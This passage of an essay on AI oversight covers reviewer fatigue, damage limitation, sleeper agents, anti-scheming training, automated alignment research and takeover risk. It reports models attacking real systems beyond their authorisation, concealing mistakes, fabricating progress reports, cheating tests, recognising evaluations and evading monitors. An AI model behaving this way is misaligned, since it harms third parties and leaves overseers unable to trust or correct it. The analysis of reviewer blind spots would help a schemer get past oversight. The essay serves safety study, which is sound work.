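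The additional machines are a fairly modest requirement. It is much harder to be sure that no more than f machines will fail, and neither guarantee holds if more do. Copies of one AI model might well fail together, as hundreds of agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

### What people miss

People are imperfect reviewers even when they work alone. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts how psychologists since Norman Mackworth in the 1940s have found that the longer people keep watch, the less likely they are to detect a brief signal. Training doesn't remove the problem. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which highly trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within ten minutes.

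Automation can make this worse by giving people less to do. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators become passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. When one does fail, they may struggle to understand why or to know what to do.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of an AI agent behaved the same way, and the agent improved from 5,000 dangerous actions in 10,000 to 100, the number they missed would fall from 350 to 30. The improved agent would be safer overall, but reviewers would be about four times as likely to miss each dangerous action, which would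 help a scheming agent that acts rarely.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this effect to people becoming more inclined to answer that nothing is there, while their ability to tell a target from a distraction changes much less. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper suggest that the effect is stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right. Someone who approves 100 commands and sees nothing go wrong may be getting much the same feedback.

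Planting failures for reviewers to find can help keep them alert. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the screens contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra screens with known targets and pointed those targets out afterward. But in another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Planting failures could therefore help people catch familiar dangers, but would probably do little to help them catch ones that nobody has thought of.

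Reviewers also choose what to check, and they check less when they trust a system. The risk with lopsided systems is that reviewers extend their trust from easy cases to hard ones, or from checkable work to judgment. Extending trust this way is often reasonable with a person, since an engineer who writes excellent code probably knows not to delete a live database. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that people make such predictions well about one another but badly about language models. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes inferring broad competence from narrow success as a fallacy of composition.

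The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues fits this worry, since failures on easy tasks didn't especially put people off. But the evidence is indirect, because none of this work showed people a run of successes on easy tasks and then tested whether they missed a failure on a hard one. Trust seems to grow with use. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of that trust may be justified.

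### Approving what agents do

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they do push back when they have a whole approach to consider. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem as approval fatigue.

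Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

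The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have reduced the number missed to 110. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful in a test environment than they would with their own files. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

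Surveys suggest that experienced developers have similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review may miss the most dangerous thing an agent does.

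Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests less. Those who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

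For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on factors such as time pressure, their trust in it and how much was at stake. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may just reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from approvals given out of fatigue could wrongly infer that its user didn't mind.

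People without a software background also approve many actions that overstep the user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day. It proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which some users might well want. But about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

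Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the system asked them about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Few participants chose "never", but those rules blocked 31 excessive actions without relying on anyone's attention. The day was simulated and nothing real was at stake, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

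### Limiting the damage

Since people miss so much, it makes sense to limit the damage a missed failure can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, there was harm that nobody could fully undo. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Like other incident reports, these don't show how common such accidents are.

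Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. It also keeps snapshots so the agent can see what each command did and undo it, and prompts the user about access to sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the agent's goal, but the system still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. The user still has to spot any remaining problems in the final review, but has one set of changes to inspect instead of dozens of requests.

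The main remedies differ in how much they depend on the system having no bad intentions:

| Remedy | Against erratic errors | Against a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage from any mistake | Still help, unless it can obtain wider permissions |
| Reversible actions | Let people undo the damage they notice | Help less if it hides the damage or leaks a secret |
| Delays | Give people time to notice | Help only if the harm shows in time |
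| Separate backups | Restore lost data | Still help if it can't reach them, but not against theft |
| Repeated sampling | Outvotes scattered errors | Helps little if the copies act together |

Delays work best for obvious damage. Suppose people take 12 hours on average to notice a wrongful deletion and are equally likely to notice it at any moment. The chance that they notice within a delay of T hours is

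1 − e^(−T/12)

A 48-hour delay would then catch about 98% of such deletions. If the harm took 30 days on average to notice, the same delay would catch only about 6%. Most accidents are obvious. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately. A scheming AI could choose harm that takes longer to show. Making a reviewer wait before answering is a different measure, and Becker and colleagues cite an experiment where it did not eliminate the problem with rare targets.

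Repeated sampling can still work for irreversible actions if several copies each propose an action before any of them acts. If an agent proposes a particular destructive command at random in 2% of runs, requiring two of three copies to agree would reduce the rate to about 0.12%. This would also block most attempts by a schemer that acted at random, but it would fail if all the copies responded to the same cue or made the same mistake.

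Narrow permissions and separate backups work best because they don't require anyone to notice the failure or know why it happened. But the backups have to be stored apart from the live database, which PocketOS didn't do.

### Mistakes and misalignment

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish accidents from adversarial behavior by what the AI knows. Their plan covers artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that match highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. They call harm a mistake if the system didn't know that its outputs would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent,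 such as by giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.

They treat the two differently because a mistake has no adversary behind it. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They list four remedies for mistakes: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify an action is safe, and deploying it in stages. They leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, and they acknowledge that this high bar is part of the reason human mistakes rarely cause it. An accident like the one at PocketOS would be far too small to count.

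For misalignment, they propose two lines of defense. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, which requires good oversight of its work. Then, in case this has failed, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. The reviewer example shows why the second line is necessary. Testing can estimate how often accidents get past the reviewers, but that rate is a poor guide to how often an adversary would, because an adversary can choose which of the reviewers' weaknesses to exploit.

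Lopsided systems are hard to classify under this division. An agent that leaves a known gap out of its report has no long-term plan, but this definition counts the omission as misalignment if the agent knows the report will mislead. Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, including "instinctive" biases, and they accept that many real cases will be mixtures. Much of what looks like bad judgment may therefore require security measures as well as better testing.

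Making the AI more capable, as they suggest, also works only if its judgment improves along with its skill. Someone watching an agent delete files usually can't tell in time whether it knows better. Limiting access works whether or not the agent knows better. A shield may too, but if developers build it from a model similar to the agent, it could miss the same dangers the agent does.

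## Which failures can be corrected

Catching a failure limits the damage from that instance, but the model can fail the same way again until it is corrected. To correct the model, a developer has to notice the failure, reproduce it, find its cause, change the system, and confirm that the change worked. Reproducing the failure and confirming the fix are slow when the system is erratic, and a scheming system can make the confirmation worthless.

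### Correcting an erratic system

An erratic system doesn't resist correction and often helps with it, as Greenblatt's agents did when they admitted to gaps in their work. In the discussion under his essay for Redwood Research, an AI company employee said that current models don't take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes, but Greenblatt was less sure.

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, however, did conceal mistakes in rare cases, which the employee called "a terrifying thing to read in a system card". Another commenter quoted a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview why a subtask was taking so long. The model had never started the subtask, but it made up technical details and said that checking would cause further delay.

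Scattered failures are hard to correct mainly because reproducing them and checking a fix take many runs. By the 3/n bound on a clean record, a developer needs about 300 clean reruns after a fix to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. A developer also needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of reproducing a 1-in-100 failure at least once. If a failure used to happen on every run, one clean rerun is enough to show that something has changed.

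Dangerous failures are often much rarer than 1 in 100. In OpenAI's internal simulations, the rate of destructive behavior was 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), which cites OpenAI's system card.

| Failure rate before the fix | Clean reruns needed |
|---|---|
| Every run | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 0.019% (Sol's rate) | about 15,800 |
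| 0.003% (GPT-5.5's rate) | about 100,000 |

Clean reruns can also mislead. If a fix reduces a failure from every run to one run in ten, a single rerun will look clean 90% of the time. If a developer tries ten useless fixes for a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, and reruns the system 300 times with each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fix will show no failures. Partial improvements are even harder to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the developer would need about 4,700 runs of each version.

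### Tracing a real failure

Anthropic had to work through these steps after four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open.

One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up no other cases as serious.

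Anthropic looked for causes by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had realized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model more about its situation might therefore prevent Opus 4.7's mistake but do little about Mythos 5's.

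A third model had called off its attack after identifying the target as real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that the company should have relied less on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A developer who relies on a model's own account of what went wrong may therefore fix the wrong problem.

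The investigation found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it on a separate test.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They could behave better or worse on the real internet than in the simulation, and Anthropic can't test this on real victims.

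### Training judgment without an answer key

A developer who understands a failure of judgment still needs a way to score it in training, and can sometimes build a test for it. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the models were working. So when training GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

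OpenAI later trained its agents to undo their own changes after long jobs without disturbing the user's changes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was significantly better at this than GPT-5.4. But when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned overall, though nearly all of the problems were minor.

To find out why, OpenAI grouped the flagged cases by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. Some of the increase came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on what it could change, or acting when the user had only asked a question. Treating existing work as its own is very close to the mistake the training was meant to prevent, so a fix for one form of bad judgment may not carry over even to similar cases.

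Progress since 2025 has been uneven. Claude's destructive actions dropped from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that an audit of the final Mythos Preview found no undisclosed destructive actions, while Opus 4.6 had several. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

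Developers can't assume that a correction will last into the next model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Sol's rate of destructive behavior was about six times GPT-5.5's.

Some judgments can't be scored now but could be later. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay pointed out that a strategy memo is much easier to evaluate after six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, and that developers could train on those results. This would be slow, and it wouldn't work for everything, since experts may still disagree after two years about whether a research program was any good.

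### Training against deception

If a schemer stops misbehaving after training, it may have lost its hidden goal or become better at hiding it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then act maliciously. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this behavior could survive the standard safety training of the time. Adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behavior in order to penalize it, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better and hide the behavior more effectively. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment is evidence about how well such behavior survives training, but not about how likely it is to arise.

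OpenAI and Apollo Research had more success in 2025 at reducing covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

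The effect was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use, where OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Although the two measures aren't directly comparable, a thirtyfold drop in artificial tests and a twofold drop in realistic chats is what we would expect if the models behaved better partly because they recognized that they were being tested.

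Direct evidence supports this too. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited these mentions out of o3's reasoning and decreased when they inserted them.

A rough calculation suggests that these remarks explain only part of the drop in covert actions. Covert actions by o3 fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if every sample in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, those samples would account for 4.5 points, or about a third of the drop. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points out of 8.4, or about two-thirds. So the training probably did more than make the models talk about tests. But the calculation can't rule out that the models sometimes recognized a test without writing that they had.

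The researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same training. The training largely suppressed the goal, although further probing found cases where the model broke the principles to pursue it. A real schemer might be harder to correct, because the researchers didn't try to make this model resist the training. In a separate experiment, further training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat the principles as slightly less binding.

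Later work suggests another reason for doubt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether models do what they think a grader rewards, even when their developer wants something else. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed this. The measure is

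grader gap = how often the copy uses the style when graders reward it − how often the other copy uses it when leadership prefers it

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. The gap tended to grow across successive versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Honesty showed the same pattern. After the later version had to promise not to use a forbidden tool, whether it kept that promise depended heavily on what it believed graders rewarded.

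Training such a model against deception might teach it only that honesty is currently rewarded. The evidence comes from unfinished versions of a model that is now old, so newer models could differ. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

This weakens the evidence from clean reruns. Suppose a schemer recognizes 98.9% of tests, about as many as GPT-5.2 could, and behaves perfectly in those. It would then fail to recognize only about three of 300 reruns as tests, so a developer would need about 27,000 clean reruns to get the evidence that 300 would otherwise provide.

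People disagree about how much to do before anyone catches an AI scheming. Barak, commenting on Greenblatt's essay, thought research should focus on measurement and monitoring, since there is currently little scheming to correct. Greenblatt replied that the evidence might never become clear. If AIs were scheming by the time they could fully automate AI research, he guessed there was only a 50% chance of evidence he would find conclusive. He also thought companies would probably keep using models internally even if people agreed those models were likely to be scheming.

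### When AI does the correcting

AI companies increasingly use models to find and fix the faults of other models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go catastrophically wrong even if none of the AI researchers are scheming. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to estimate the chance that the next, more capable generation is a schemer, and people release the new model if the estimate is low enough. Their argument has four steps:

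1. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests.
2. Deciding what these results mean, and combining them into one estimate, takes judgment that people systematically get wrong.
3. AI trained on human feedback will make similar errors, and people will find them harder to spot than errors in human research.
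4. Trial and error can't correct the estimate, because the first sign of a mistake may be the release of a dangerous model.

Anthropic's simulated reruns illustrate the problem with substitutes. Combining results can fail in the same way as adding reviewers who share a blind spot. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or a schemer, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is a schemer falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have reported the same results for a schemer, the chance that the model is a schemer is nearly 5%.

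The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot is plausible but mostly untested. Bowkis and colleagues reason that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

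The paper reports errors in current models. On impossible coding tasks, it found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But people caught these errors, and the paper acknowledges that many like them are still fairly easy to catch. It doesn't compare how many errors survive review in AI research and in human research.

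Greenblatt's experience somewhat supports their worry about training on approval. He used tailored instructions and AI reviewers to deal with his agents' misleading work, and estimated that this solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. But reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the agents had already been reviewing it during the work, perhaps because the agents had adapted it to satisfy reviewers. Similarly, but without any repeated review, one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated.

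The claim that trial and error can't help is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have both learned from serious incidents that fell far short of catastrophe, and if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, some of those lessons should carry over. But developers can learn this way only while failures are survivable and visible. Small risks also add up across generations. If each generation's estimate has a 2% chance of leading to a schemer's approval, the chance of approving at least one over ten generations is about 18%.

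Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to hard ones, but to know whether it had, they would need some way to judge the AI's work on the hard tasks. Or they could break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. But some of the parts would still require judgment, and existing methods for recombining them don't handle evidence with shared weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing both ideas on problems that experts can judge but other people can't.

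Making AI more careful wouldn't be enough either. Wei Dai, another commenter on Greenblatt's essay, suggested that an AI that tries hard but isn't good enough might be the more serious problem. People notice careless work because it shows up even on easy tasks. Such an AI, however, could produce flawed solutions to alignment problems that convince both people and itself.

### Would better judgment make better schemers?

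Improving an AI's judgment should reduce its blunders and make its safety research more reliable, but it could also give the AI the foresight and caution it would need to scheme.

One of Greenblatt's critics argued that the danger is largely self-limiting. Any takeover would involve a huge number of tasks that are hard to check, and agents that care more about looking successful than succeeding would botch those too. For example, they would be easy to cheat when buying military equipment. Elizabeth Holmes deceived people well enough to keep her blood-testing company going for years, but it still failed because the product never worked. On this view, AIs won't be running everything unless they overcome their sloppiness, in which case they will no longer have this particular problem.

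Greenblatt answered that it depends on why the AIs are sloppy. If an AI can't do better, its schemes will suffer too. But if it could do better and is aiming at something else, its careless work is weak evidence of how well it would pursue its own aims. He thinks current models are somewhere in between. Another commenter compared AIs to enslaved people, who might do as little as possible for a slaveholder and still work hard at a rebellion.

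Greenblatt was also describing much more capable systems, which could run the research and manufacturing for a robot army. People can see whether a robot army works, so developers could train AI to build one well while it still did poor research on questions that nobody can check. He expects sloppy research and takeover to become serious dangers at different stages, even if they share an underlying cause.

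The critic is right that agents' current sloppiness would hinder a long plan. But Greenblatt's distinction undermines the idea that fixing the sloppiness would also remove the danger. Agents trained to finish what they start could still aim at apparent success and become better at achieving it.

Greenblatt thinks the chance that an AI schemes is closely related to how well it can reason, including about complex plans, without writing its thoughts down. In October 2024 he estimated about a 4% chance of scheming for a model significantly more capable than Mythos Preview and trained in basically the same way. He expected about two-thirds of such cases to be inept, with strategies much worse than the model's software work. Better judgment could make scheming both more likely and less inept.

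Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely the system is to have a goal worth scheming for. If B is the saving from fewer blunders, w is the chance of such a goal, Δ is the increase in the chance that a scheme succeeds, and L is the loss if it does, then better judgment is worthwhile when

B > w × Δ × L

Suppose better judgment cuts the yearly cost of blunders from $10 million to $2 million but raises a scheme's chance of success from 5% to 50%. If w is 1%, the improvement pays as long as a successful scheme would cost less than about $1.8 billion a year. If w is 4%, the limit is about $440 million. The formula holds w fixed, so it understates the risk if better judgment also makes scheming more likely. Training against deception also leaves w more uncertain than any other number in the formula.

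Some kinds of judgment are safer to improve than others. A scheming AI gains little from learning to leave a user's edits alone or to ask before deleting something, but a great deal from learning to predict what reviewers will notice. Foresight about consequences falls in between, because it prevents accidents but also helps a schemer's plans succeed.

Keeping a model's judgment poor wouldn't prevent it from developing some of these abilities. Apollo Research reports that in one experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A developer who avoided training judgment could still end up with a model that recognizes tests, and its poor judgment would still lead it to delete the wrong files.
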